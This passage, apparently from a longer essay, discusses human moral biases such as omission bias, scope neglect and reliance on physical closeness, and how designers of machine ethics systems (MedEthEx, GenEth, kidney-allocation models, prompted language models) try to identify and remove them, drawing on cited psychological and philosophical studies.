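Sunstein calls these cases errors by the standard of what he terms weak consequentialism, the view that consequences matter, perhaps alongside rights. He hoped that almost everyone could accept it. Adler objected that the view is ambiguous. If it means only that consequences count for something, a deontologist can agree and still think, without making a mistake, that a ban on harmful acts outweighs them. If it means that consequences often override such bans, Sunstein is no longer neutral. Sunstein conceded that many of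 his examples fail if the view is very weak, but he expected most people to admit on reflection that their intuitions had misfired. His argument then relies on the reflection test, which someone has to run.

Ilana Ritov, a psychologist who studies omission bias, made a related objection in *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005). She argued that heuristics and deontological rules are separate sources of judgment. People use heuristics automatically but maintain deontological rules deliberately, even if the rules began as gut reactions. This distinction seems right, and designers can test for it. A rule was probably a shortcut if people drop it once they see its bad consequences, but if they still keep it, calling it a bias requires a further argument.

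### Harm at close quarters

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, has made such an argument against some deontological judgments. Starting in 2001, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Cases like pushing the man off the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than cases like switching the trolley. Greene concluded that typically deontological judgments are driven by emotional processes, and typically consequentialist ones by slower, more deliberate processes.

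He then applies the origin test. For most of human history, people could only hurt each other at close range, so evolution gave them a strong aversion to hitting and pushing but none to pulling levers. Singer, who endorses the argument, asks why it should matter morally that a way of killing was already possible a million years ago. If deontological intuitions are responses to physical closeness, and closeness is morally irrelevant, we should not trust them.

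*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) objects to each version of this reasoning. If Greene distrusts deontological intuitions because emotions drive them, he has to show that emotions are a bad guide to morality, and a long philosophical tradition holds that they are a good one. If he distrusts them because the emotions are crude shortcuts, he must already know the right answers to tell that the shortcuts miss them. Appealing to evolution does not help, because evolution presumably shaped consequentialist intuitions as well.

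Berker accepts the remaining claim, that closeness is morally irrelevant, but points out that it is a moral judgment reached by reflection alone and would be just as plausible if nobody had scanned a brain. He also denies that closeness explains deontological judgments. In a case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can save them by pushing the tray, but it will swing round and crush a bystander. This is a personal harm by Greene's original criteria, yet Kamm thinks that pushing the tray is permissible. Greene has since agreed that the criteria do not work.

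The philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas. A majority saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of the 22 impersonal ones. Some of the remaining dilemmas described crimes for private gain, which utilitarians also condemn. So comparing all the personal cases with all the impersonal ones shows little about the two kinds of theory. In 2011 Kahane added that utilitarians rely on the intuition that pain is bad, an intuition that also has an evolutionary history. Anyone who uses evolution to discredit only their opponents' intuitions therefore has to explain why it does not discredit their own.

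Greene answered Berker in a draft he circulated in 2010, *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, and published a fuller case in 2014. In the later work, he compares moral emotions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for the scenes their makers had in mind. He argues that people should rely on these emotions less when they face unfamiliar problems, for which neither evolution nor experience could have tuned them. This use of the origin test is more modest and more convincing, because it supports caution about new problems without claiming that deliberate reasoning must lead to utilitarianism. In *Neuroscience and Ethics*, Liao reads Greene charitably, as trying to discredit beliefs by showing where they came from, but still concludes that Greene fails to undermine deontological judgments.

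Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data help separate the two influences. Some participants rated a man who pushes someone in front of the trolley, and others rated a man who drops someone onto the track by pulling a lever. Both men use a death to stop the trolley, but only the first touches his victim. Pushing got an average rating of 5.3, dropping 4.5 and the ordinary switch 3.7, so touch accounted for about half the difference between pushing and switching.

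No more than 14 percent of the philosophers surveyed said that it is worse to harm someone face to face, while about 60 percent said that using a death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Designers could therefore remove the effect of touch with little objection, but the principle against using a death as a means would remain in dispute. Participants without philosophy degrees supported that principle more often after reading about pushing someone (60 percent) than about dropping someone (50 percent), so some of their support may have come from a dislike of touch.

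### Doing harm and allowing it

Omission bias is the hardest case because it resembles a distinction that many philosophers have carefully defended. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot compared two hospitals. In the first, doctors have one large dose of a scarce drug and give it to five patients who each need a fifth of it, so a sixth patient, who needs the whole dose, dies. In the second, doctors could save five patients by killing a healthy man and making a serum from his body. In both hospitals five people live and one dies, but almost everyone approves of the first plan and condemns the second. Foot argued that this is because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.

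In 1989, Warren Quinn gave a deeper rationale for treating harming someone as worse than failing to help them. He argued that if others were permitted to harm a person whenever doing so produced a greater total good, that person's body and life would be resources for everyone and not really his own. Having a say over oneself therefore requires strong protection against being harmed. A right to help from others cannot be equally strong, because the two rights would constantly conflict.

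Quinn thought a person could do harm, and not just allow it, without moving. He imagined a train on automatic control, carrying rescuers to five people in danger. You are in the cab when you see a man trapped on the track ahead. If you leave the brakes alone so that the rescue can go on, Quinn says you have done harm, because you want the train to keep going and it kills him. His view therefore does not support a person who excuses herself because she touched nothing, which is omission bias.

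The four tests do not give the same verdict on the distinction itself. It passes the consistency test if killing and letting die are different acts, but whether that difference matters is the question in dispute. Many philosophers keep the distinction after long reflection, although their judgments of particular cases are less steady. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), philosophers judged pairs of cases such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. The order of the cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's, but it did not change their support for the general principle. On the origins test, Sunstein's account would explain why people overuse the distinction, but it could still be correct where Foot and Quinn use it. On the theory test, consequentialists reject the distinction and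 most deontologists keep it.

Quinn's rationale protects one person from being sacrificed for others, so it has little bearing when the same person faces both risks. For example, a patient may die with or without a donor heart. If the transplant is the smaller risk and she would choose it, a surgeon who declines the heart because a death on the table would feel worse isn't protecting her rights. In that case, many deontologists could agree with consequentialists that giving extra weight to deaths caused by acting is a mistake.

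### The deer at the side of the road

The paired-frame test is meant to measure a preference for inaction without deciding which outcome is better. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a driver who has hit a deer. The deer lies badly injured on a forest road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the driver must decide whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the driver must decide whether to stop the friend.

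| Start the killing? | Stop the killing? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It dies quickly in both versions | Consistent |
| No | Yes | It goes on suffering in both versions | Consistent |
| No | No | It suffers in the first version and dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | It dies in the first version and suffers in the second | Action bias |

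The paired test is much better than counting how often someone chooses to do nothing. A person who thinks it wrong to kill the deer will refuse to start the killing, and a simple count would record that as a preference for inaction. In the paired test, she also says she would stop the friend, which shows that she cares about the outcome.

But under this test, people are consistent only if they want the same outcome in both versions, and people can also be consistent by following the same principle. Suppose a woman believes that she should interfere only when she has a clearly sufficient reason, and she is unsure whether the deer would be better off dead. She won't order the killing, and she won't overrule a friend who has decided on it. She answers "no" both times because she follows the same principle, and she never claims both that the deer should die and that it should live.

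The earlier formula for the transplant machine makes the disagreement precise. Let *s* be how bad she thinks the deer's continued suffering is, *d* how bad she thinks killing it is, and *k* again the weight on harm from acting. She starts the killing only if *k* × *d* is less than *s*, and stops it only if *k* × *s* is less than *d*. With *k* = 2 and *s* = 10, she answers "no" to both whenever *d* is between 5 and 20. With *k* = 1, she answers "no" to both only if *d* is exactly 10. Two "no" answers are therefore good evidence that someone gives acting extra weight. Whether that weight is a bias depends on whether *k* should be 1, which consequentialists and deontologists already disagreed about.

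Lee and colleagues build the consequentialist answer into their method. They assume that anyone who applies a moral view consistently will favour the same outcome in both versions of a dilemma. To select dilemmas, they had language models play five kinds of moral philosopher and chose cases on which the philosophers disagreed, ignoring double "no" answers when identifying real disagreements. In such cases *s* and *d* are likely to be close, and that is when a principled reluctance to interfere produces two "no" answers. Lee and colleagues correctly say that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better, but the objection concerns what they count as consistent.

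The two versions may not be quite equivalent either. A friend who has already prepared to kill the deer presumably thinks it is the right thing to do, which gives an unsure driver some evidence that it is. Stopping someone also overrides their decision, while declining to give an order does not.

The principle of non-interference still doesn't justify the answers of everyone who says "no" twice. Most of these people have probably never considered such a principle, and some would be embarrassed to see their two answers side by side. Researchers could show people both versions together and ask whether they stand by their answers. They could also add a third version in which the driver must press one of two buttons, so that doing nothing is impossible. Someone who refused to order a quick death but chose it without hesitation in the third version would have to explain why her reluctance to act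 should outweigh so much suffering for the deer.

### Where the theories agree

Under most moral theories, people would be making an error when their judgments change with the wording or order of the cases, when a photograph increases their sympathy for a victim, or when physical contact increases their horror at a harm. Favouritism in a public role would also be an error, as would ignoring how many people a choice will help, unless Taurek is right that the numbers should not count in themselves. Few philosophers would object to a designer removing these tendencies.

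People still dispute whether it is an error to favor those we are personally loyal to, to give special weight to a person who faces certain death, or to treat doing harm as worse than allowing it. The designer has to take a position on each and should be ready to defend it as a moral position. It also helps to divide a tendency into parts before judging it. For example, a transplant machine could weigh the risks of accepting and declining a heart equally, because both fall on the same patient, and still refuse to kill one patient to supply organs for five. The term "omission bias" is too broad if it covers both weighing those risks unequally and refusing to kill.

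## How would removing a bias change an agent's verdicts?

Removing a bias changes an agent's verdict only in cases where the bias would have been decisive. Researchers can use simple models to identify those cases and estimate how many lives depend on them.

### A vaccine that can kill

Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely but kills *d* in 10,000 through side effects. An agent that counts all deaths equally vaccinates whenever *d* is below 10. A parent who gives double weight to deaths she causes compares 2 × *d* with 10, so she vaccinates only when *d* is below 5. In the notation of the transplant example, the agent has *k* = 1 and the parent has *k* = 2.

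| Vaccine deaths per 10,000 | Agent (*k* = 1) | Parent (*k* = 2) | Extra deaths per 10,000 under the parent's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Vaccinates | Vaccinates | 0 |
| 6 | Vaccinates | Refuses | 4 |
| 9 | Vaccinates | Refuses | 1 |
| 12 | Refuses | Refuses | 0 |

They disagree only when *d* is between 5 and 10. The parent's rule adds the most risk of death just above 5, where she turns down a vaccine that would nearly halve the death rate, and adds almost none near 10. In general, the range runs from 10/*k* to 10, so a heavier weight widens it.

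The example comes from Ritov and Baron (1990). *Reluctance to vaccinate* modelled it on the whooping-cough vaccine then in use, and put that vaccine's risk at one serious, permanent neurological injury in 310,000 doses, far below the damage the disease used to do. If a vaccine is 100 times safer than the disease, a parent would have to count a death she causes by vaccinating more than 100 times as heavily as a death from the disease to justify refusing it. So a parent who refuses it probably overestimates its risk or follows an absolute rule against causing a death. If she overestimates the risk, an agent would disagree with her because it had better facts, and its lack of omission bias would make no difference.

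### What the students chose

In Ritov and Baron's first experiment, 53 students read about a disease like this one and a vaccine that cost two dollars per child, then said how much risk of death from the vaccine the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. An agent that counts deaths equally would accept 9 in 10,000, because the vaccine would save one child in 10,000 on balance. Only 9 percent of the students accepted that much, while 57 percent set a limit between 1 and 8 in 10,000 and 23 percent would tolerate no risk. Raising the price to ten dollars made no difference, so the students were not refusing in order to save money.

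Some students may have disliked compulsion more than they disliked causing deaths. A second experiment, with 28 students, makes this less likely to be the main reason. After excluding four who had misunderstood the task, Ritov and Baron found an average limit of about 5.5 deaths in 10,000 for vaccinating one's own child and 5.8 for supporting a law. A limit of 5.5 implies a *k* of about 1.8, close to the parent's *k* in the model.

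The first experiment also included a vaccine whose side effects would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. With it, the share of students who accepted the maximum risk rose from 9 to 47 percent. This vaccine causes just as many deaths, so the students cannot simply have been giving the same extra weight to every death they caused. Many of them seem to have objected specifically to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, which resembles the deontological objection to sacrificing one person for others.

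Ritov and Baron reply with a choice between killing 5 people and letting 10 die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in it is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would prefer you to act. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a treatment killed 15 percent of patients and the untreated disease killed 20 percent. In 13 percent of cases, people refused the treatment because they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. The result was equally strong when people imagined being the patient. Quinn's concern about sacrificing one person for others does not cover that case.

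In some versions of the second experiment, students learned that all the vaccine's deaths would occur among a susceptible 1 percent of children, whom no available test could identify. Each child's overall risk stayed the same, but the average limit for vaccinating one's own child fell from 5.5 to about 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when the description linked the susceptibility to a particular chemical in the body. Describing a susceptible group for the flu had no such effect. Ritov and Baron think that reminding people of missing information makes them reluctant to act, even when nobody can obtain the information. An agent with *k* = 1 could still have this tendency and hold back whenever a case file mentioned something unknown, so designers would have to test for it separately.

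### The dispute over omission bias

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, deny that such studies show a general reluctance to vaccinate. They questioned 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. The parent in the model would refuse in that case, since 2 × 10 is more than 10. Connolly and Reb also found problems with earlier measures that could have made most people seem opposed to vaccination.

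Ritov and Baron's data support some of this doubt. The scale in their second experiment stopped at 10, so a student who would have vaccinated even at 12 could not say so, and careless answers could only make the group look more reluctant. In a fourth experiment, 40 students could name any flu death rate above which they would vaccinate. For a vaccine that kills 10 in 100,000, their average answer was 2,584 in 100,000, which implies a *k* of about 258. For one that kills 1,000 in 100,000, the implied *k* was about 11. A few very high answers can inflate such averages, and similar students seem unlikely to have had a weight near 2 in one experiment and over 250 in another. Both formats showed a reluctance to vaccinate, but neither gives a reliable figure for its size. Designers therefore can't use these studies to predict how often an agent with *k* = 1 would disagree with parents.

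Connolly and Reb think that people choose the option they expect to regret less if things go badly. This led some of their respondents to vaccinate and others to refuse, and few cited the difference between action and inaction when they explained their choices. If this is right, an agent that feels no regret would vaccinate at *d* = 8, where a parent who dreads having killed her child refuses, and would decline at *d* = 12, where a parent who dreads having done nothing accepts. Ritov and Baron had already argued that regret is a poor justification for refusing, because the parent feels the regret but the child bears the risk.

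In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) answered with new data that again showed omission bias. They agreed that people differ a great deal and that some lean towards acting, but argued that the bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority has it. They traced it mainly to a distinction between causing harm directly and indirectly. If so, an agent that treated acting and not acting alike could still reproduce much of the human pattern of verdicts by giving extra weight to direct harm.

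*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call moderate. The estimate was imprecise, ranging from 0.14 to 0.77, and there was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions. An agent without it might therefore disagree with people less about whether to vaccinate than about how much to blame a doctor for any harm that results.

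### A hundred lives for certain

A model of scope neglect must make the value of saving lives grow more slowly than the number saved. In one simple version, saving *N* lives has a value of √*N*. Suppose a rescue team can either save 100 people for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving 300 and otherwise save nobody. Under the square-root rule, the certain rescue scores 10 and the gamble scores half of 17.3, or about 8.7, so the team chooses the certain rescue. An agent that values lives in proportion to their number compares 100 with an average of 150 and chooses the gamble.

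If the team could save either 100 or 300 people without any risk, it would choose 300 under either rule, because a larger number has a larger square root. The rules can lead to different choices when the team must weigh lives saved against something else, such as probability or money. Real people can be much less sensitive to numbers than the square-root rule. Under that rule, the average offer to save 200,000 birds from drowning would have been ten times the offer for 2,000, but the actual offers were about the same.

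A team that values every life equally might still choose the certain rescue because it is unwilling to accept an even chance of saving nobody. Economists call this risk aversion, and it doesn't require neglecting scope. The square-root rule describes it too if the team applies the rule to the total number of people saved.

A choice without risk can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the team can save either 400 people in one town or 150 in each of two villages. A risk-averse team saves the town, because 400 is more than 300. A team whose concern grows more slowly with each additional person in a group scores the town at 20 and each village at 12.2. It saves the villages, which together score 24.5, and lets 100 more people die. If someone described the town as two districts of 200 people, its score would rise to 28.3 and the second team would save the town instead, so that team fails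 the consistency test.

Whether risk aversion is defensible depends partly on who would benefit. If the 100 people are already known, the gamble could deprive them of a certain rescue. But if the same 300 people face both options and nobody knows which 100 the certain rescue would save, each person has a one in three chance of surviving with the certain rescue and a one in two chance with the gamble. Ritov and Baron's argument about random victims would favour the gamble, since everyone affected would prefer it. Someone could still reasonably refuse the gamble because losing all 300 would destroy a community.

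Caution also makes less sense when the choice comes up often. A team that faces it 100 times, with independent outcomes, saves 10,000 people by always choosing the safe option and about 15,000 on average by always gambling. The chance that gambling saves fewer people is below one in a thousand. A person may face one such decision in a career, whereas an agent working in many places could face thousands. Risk aversion that is sensible for a person could therefore lead an agent to save fewer people overall, unless a single event, such as the failure of a drug used in every case, would decide all the gambles together.

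### Thinking without human limits

Some human tendencies may come from a shortage of time or brainpower. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces the character of human thought to three limits:

- **Time:** a person learns from less than a million hours of experience.
- **Computation:** each person has one brain with a fixed capacity.
- **Communication:** people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another.

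He argues that these limits explain human strengths as well as errors. People learn from a few examples, break problems into parts, and pass on knowledge through teaching and writing because these limits force them to.

Machines need not share these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion word fragments, about as much as a person would say by talking without a break for more than 5,000 years. Griffiths also gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which a computer can solve in at most 20 moves by looking up the solution in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves because they rely on memorised routines and intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Their methods, however, fit into a short booklet. Experts at the board game Go sometimes found an AI system's moves alien because they served no recognisable intermediate goal. A transplant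 system could be just as puzzling if it declined a good heart today for a small expected advantage to the waiting list months later.

Griffiths describes how a thinker with limited resources should choose between ways of thinking. The value of a computation is the expected value of the best action it identifies, minus the value of the resources it uses. Suppose a doctor's rule of thumb goes wrong in one case in 100 and loses 50 points each time it does, an average loss of half a point per case. Working out every case in full would avoid that loss but use two points' worth of her time and attention per case, so she should keep the rule. If the same calculation uses only a hundredth of a point's worth of a machine's resources, the machine should work out every case in full. It will then disagree with the doctor in one case in 100, even though both are using their resources well.

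Faster computation removes the errors people make to save effort, but it doesn't change what they value. A parent who refuses the vaccine at *d* = 7 out of habit might change her mind after working through the numbers. A machine built on a considered belief that causing a death is worse than allowing one would still refuse, however fast it was. Griffiths takes his examples from games, learning and language. Motives such as regret or love for one's own child don't obviously come from limited computation.

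Some machines would also face limits much like ours. Griffiths mentions space probes, which have little power and a slow connection to Earth. A rescue robot cut off from its operators in a collapsed building would face similar limits and need shortcuts in its reasoning. Those shortcuts would sometimes fail, though perhaps in different cases from a human rescuer's.

### Theories that come apart

A designer who replaces human tendencies with a moral theory has to specify the theory exactly. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) examine the proposal to build moral machines on consequentialist principles and point out that consequentialism has many "free variables", settings about which people's intuitions conflict. For example, utilitarians disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants, and about whether to maximise total or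 average welfare.

These settings rarely matter in ordinary work, so two nurses who disagreed about them could work together for decades without noticing. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain usually increases his pleasure and also gives him what he wants. Total and average welfare rank her options in the same order as long as the number of people stays fixed, because the average is the total divided by that number.

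An agent that can affect how many people exist may choose differently depending on whether it maximises total or average welfare. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 8. One policy raises everyone to 9, for a total of 90 billion and an average of 9. Another leaves them at 8 and adds 20 billion people with a welfare of 5, for a total of 180 billion and an average of 6. An agent that maximises the total picks the second policy, and one that maximises the average picks the first. If only pleasure mattered, an agent that could give everyone a permanently pleasant drug would have a reason to do so, even if most people did not want it.

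The two ways of valuing lives also diverge as the stakes grow. Given a choice between saving 100 people for certain and gambling on saving 300, someone using the square-root rule gambles only if the chance of success is above 58 percent, while a proportional agent needs just over 33 percent. If the gamble could save a million people, the thresholds fall to 1 percent and 0.01 percent. The proportional agent would therefore accept a chance of one in 1,000, letting 100 people die for a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody. Many people who care about large numbers would hesitate to do that. A designer who tested the agent only on small rescues might never discover this behavior.

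*Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) observes that machine ethics usually assumes agents less capable than people, which developers improve step by step within a human society. Those assumptions may not hold for agents with human-level or greater abilities. Its companion paper, *Which consequentialism?*, compares human-level machines built to follow a moral theory with people who profess the same principles. A person who professes to maximise total welfare still has friends, ordinary moral feelings and colleagues who would object, so she might stop and reconsider before acting on a strange conclusion. A machine that has only the stated principle would have no such reason to stop. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments.

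### A thousand copies of one mistake

Griffiths notes that builders can copy what one machine has learned into another. They can copy its mistakes just as easily. Suppose 1,000 clinics each serve 10,000 children, the disease kills 10 in 10,000 and the vaccine kills 8. If every clinic vaccinates, 8,000 children die, and if none does, 10,000 die. Suppose each clinic's doctor, independently of the others, has a 30 percent chance of overestimating the vaccine's risk and refusing to use it. About 300 clinics will refuse, and about 8,600 children will die.

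Suppose copies of one agent then replace the doctors, and the agent also has a 30 percent chance of containing this error. The expected number of deaths is still 8,600, but there is now a 70 percent chance that 8,000 children die and a 30 percent chance that 10,000 do. Copying makes the worst result far more likely. It can also make the error harder to find, because if every clinic refuses to vaccinate, officials can't compare their death rates with those of clinics that do.

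Averaging people's estimates cancels their errors only to the extent that the errors are unrelated. Suppose *n* people estimate a risk, and each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. If these parts have variances *S* and *I*, the variance of the group's average error is *S* + *I*/*n*. With 1,000 people, the individual part almost disappears, but the shared part remains. Averaging the views of many parents would therefore not remove an omission bias that most of them had.

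People with the same bias have it to different degrees. In Ritov and Baron's first experiment, the highest vaccine risk that people would accept ranged from none to the maximum. As a vaccine becomes riskier, a group like this abandons it a few people at a time, whereas identical agents with the same information all reject it at the same level of risk.

Copies of a language model can answer the same question differently, because the software usually picks words partly at random and users give the copies different information. This variation does little to offset a bias that training has given all of them. But once developers find a shared error, they can correct every copy at once, while retraining 1,000 doctors could take years.

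## How do designers try to remove biases from a moral agent?

Designers who remove a bias from a moral agent have to replace it with another standard, which someone has to choose. In the oldest method, ethicists choose it by agreeing on what to do in particular cases. Other researchers have tried to work out how the public would judge without its biases, or to adjust principles and judgments until they fit together. With a language model, people can write an instruction and see whether the answers improve.

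### Rules learned from ethicists

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson argued that a machine could follow utilitarianism better than people do. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, one of their first programs, which was an attempt to do this. The user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant each option would be for each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the option with the highest total.

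Jeremy favours no one and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but the team had doubts about utilitarianism, so they turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory. Ross held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one in a particular case. He relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. The team objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, by always declaring the convenient duty the most important one.

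Their next program, MedEthEx, replaced that intuition with a fixed rule for one medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx learns the rule in four steps:

1. An ethicist scores both options on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.
2. The ethicist states which option is right.
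3. The program subtracts the wrong option's scores from the right option's scores.
4. It searches for the least specific rule that fits all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die. Compared with trying again to change the patient's mind, accepting the refusal scores 4 points worse on avoiding harm, 4 worse on doing good and 3 better on autonomy. The ethicists would accept it, so the program infers that a 3-point advantage on autonomy outweighs everything else. The ethicists would try again in another case, where a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months.

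Four training cases were enough to produce a rule that covered all 18 possible combinations of scores. Under this rule, the health worker challenges a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to either any harm or a large loss of benefit.

The right answers for MedEthEx came from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist. But part of the moral decision comes earlier, in the scoring. Accepting a patient's refusal of the antibiotic gets −2 on avoiding harm, the worst possible score, although the infection kills the patient and the doctor only allows it. Because the scores do not record whether a doctor causes harm or allows it, MedEthEx cannot treat causing it as worse. This seems to matter little when the same patient faces both risks. But in a case like Foot's, where doctors could kill one man to save five, the scores would omit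 the distinction that matters most to deontologists.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas, using a new program that looks for contradictions between cases. Suppose an ethicist wants an automated car to take over from a speeding driver, but not from one who is speeding to a hospital. If she has scored the cases only on speed and the driver's autonomy, their scores are identical and her answers contradict each other. She then has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases, such as preventing harm to people, or score the existing features on a finer scale.

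This automates the consistency test, but when the ethicist's answers conflict, it assumes that they are correct and that her description of the cases is incomplete. An ethicist swayed by the wording would also contradict herself, and framing effects do sway trained philosophers. She could then remove the contradiction by adding "harm caused by acting" as a feature, which would write omission bias into the rule.

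Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This is a sensible precaution, but it means their method removes only tendencies that ethicists already agree are errors. People still have to settle disputes over loyalty or over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it.

As a test of the rules, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four areas, including search and rescue and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88 percent, and a majority agreed with the program on each question. But one of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the answers matched in 95 of 112 cases, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were also cases the program had learned from. Because the test measures agreement with ethicists, it cannot reveal an error that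 the ethicists share.

### What people would judge without their biases

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to avoid choosing principles for the machine, because moral theorists disagree about which to choose. They start from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who thought that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming his prediction. They suggest that researchers could similarly predict what the public would think about other moral questions if people were informed, rational and impartial. This standard resembles Firth's ideal observer, but its values come from the public.

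The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has developed this idea for kidney allocation with the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. All three contributed to a paper by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), *Computational ethics*, which summarises the method:

1. Researchers ask the public which features of patients should matter, such as urgency, and which should not, such as race.
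2. They show people pairs of patients with different profiles and ask who should get the kidney.
3. They train a model to estimate how much weight people give each feature.
4. They adjust the model using further experiments on what unbiased people would choose.

One common model gives each patient a strength. It predicts that the share of people who choose one patient over another equals the chosen patient's strength divided by the two patients' combined strength. Suppose 60 percent of participants choose a white patient over an otherwise identical black patient, although most of them said that race should not matter. The model would give the white patient a strength of 3 and the black patient a strength of 2. Removing race from the model makes the strengths equal, so the model predicts that each patient would be chosen half the time.

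The public decides which features matter and how much, but researchers decide which influences on the public's judgments count as distortions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that correcting for ignorance, emotion or bias does not impose an outside standard, because people already criticise each other's judgments on these grounds. This argument is a version of the reflection test, which works well for racial bias but less well for favouritism towards family and friends. They count such favouritism as a bias too, but Bernard Williams and many others would defend some of it outside public roles.

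The fourth step is the hardest. Researchers can delete race from a model because race is a feature of the patient, but a framing effect comes from how the researchers worded the question. To correct for it, they would need to know how people would answer if wording did not affect them. Asking people to reflect may not reveal this, since reflection did not remove framing effects among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied.

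People's answers can also shift for reasons unrelated to the patients. In Chan, Doyle and colleagues' *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, participants answered 14 questions and then received a randomly assigned assessment of their morality that appeared to come from an AI system. Participants who were told that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with a higher life expectancy. A model trained on those choices would have learned the suggestion as if it were one of the participants' values. The problem would be worse if people already knew what an allocation system favoured when researchers asked for their views.

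Such models also may not capture how people decide. Many earlier models assume that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per unit and that people's preferences are stable. But when Keswani and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, 10 used thresholds or otherwise let a feature's importance vary. For example, someone might ignore age below 70 and count it heavily above that. A model that subtracts the same amount for every year would then rank a 30-year-old above a 50-year-old, although this person sees no difference between them.

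Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. Keswani and colleagues think a good model should keep the rules that people apply on reflection and drop the noise in how they apply them. This is a reasonable goal, but the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone. A participant who reverses her answer may have been careless the first time, or she may have just worked out what she thinks. Interviews help, though people's accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate, and 20 people are too few to show how common each pattern is. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used carefully, with a lot of human oversight.

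### Adjusting principles and judgments together

Awad and colleagues propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium, in which groups of researchers, rather than a single person, make principles and judgments consistent with each other. The principles are written as code or mathematics, and the judgments are statistics from representative samples of experts and the public. When a principle and a judgment conflict in a test case, the researchers change one and test more cases. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson also contributed to the paper, and the proposal in effect combines their formal rules with the kidney project's surveys.

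Awad and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical algorithm for allocating kidneys that gives priority to patients in better general health. The principle seems reasonable, but when researchers run the algorithm on patient data, they find that it puts poorer patients at a serious disadvantage, because poverty often brings other illnesses. They adjust the principle to reduce this effect and test it again. In other cases, people's judgments should change instead. Most people do not know how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves, and learning about it might bring their views closer to those of experts.

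The proposal has no rule for deciding which side should give way. In 2016, Germany set up a commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, which ruled that a car must not use victims' ages to decide whom to save. In surveys, the public typically chose to spare the young over the old. Researchers could make the two agree by letting cars consider age or by overruling the public, but either choice puts one group's judgment above the other's. Awad and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from political philosophy, such as public deliberation, but largely leave open who decides.

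A principle and a judgment can also agree because both contain the same bias. Suppose most people, like the parent in the vaccine example, give double weight to deaths caused by acting. Their judgments would match a formal principle that sets *k* to 2, and researchers who tested it on vaccines would find no conflict. They might find one if they asked which option people would want for themselves when all the risks fall on the same person. Whether researchers detect a shared bias therefore depends heavily on who chooses the test cases and whether they look for ones that could conflict with the principle.

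### Instructions to language models

A designer can try to correct a bias in a language model by adding a few sentences to the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested this for omission bias with the paired-frame test, which presents each dilemma twice with the default reversed. They used a language model to rewrite 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection as pairs, then kept the 218 pairs on which their simulated philosophers favoured opposite outcomes. These are roughly the cases that Anderson and Anderson would not let a machine decide.

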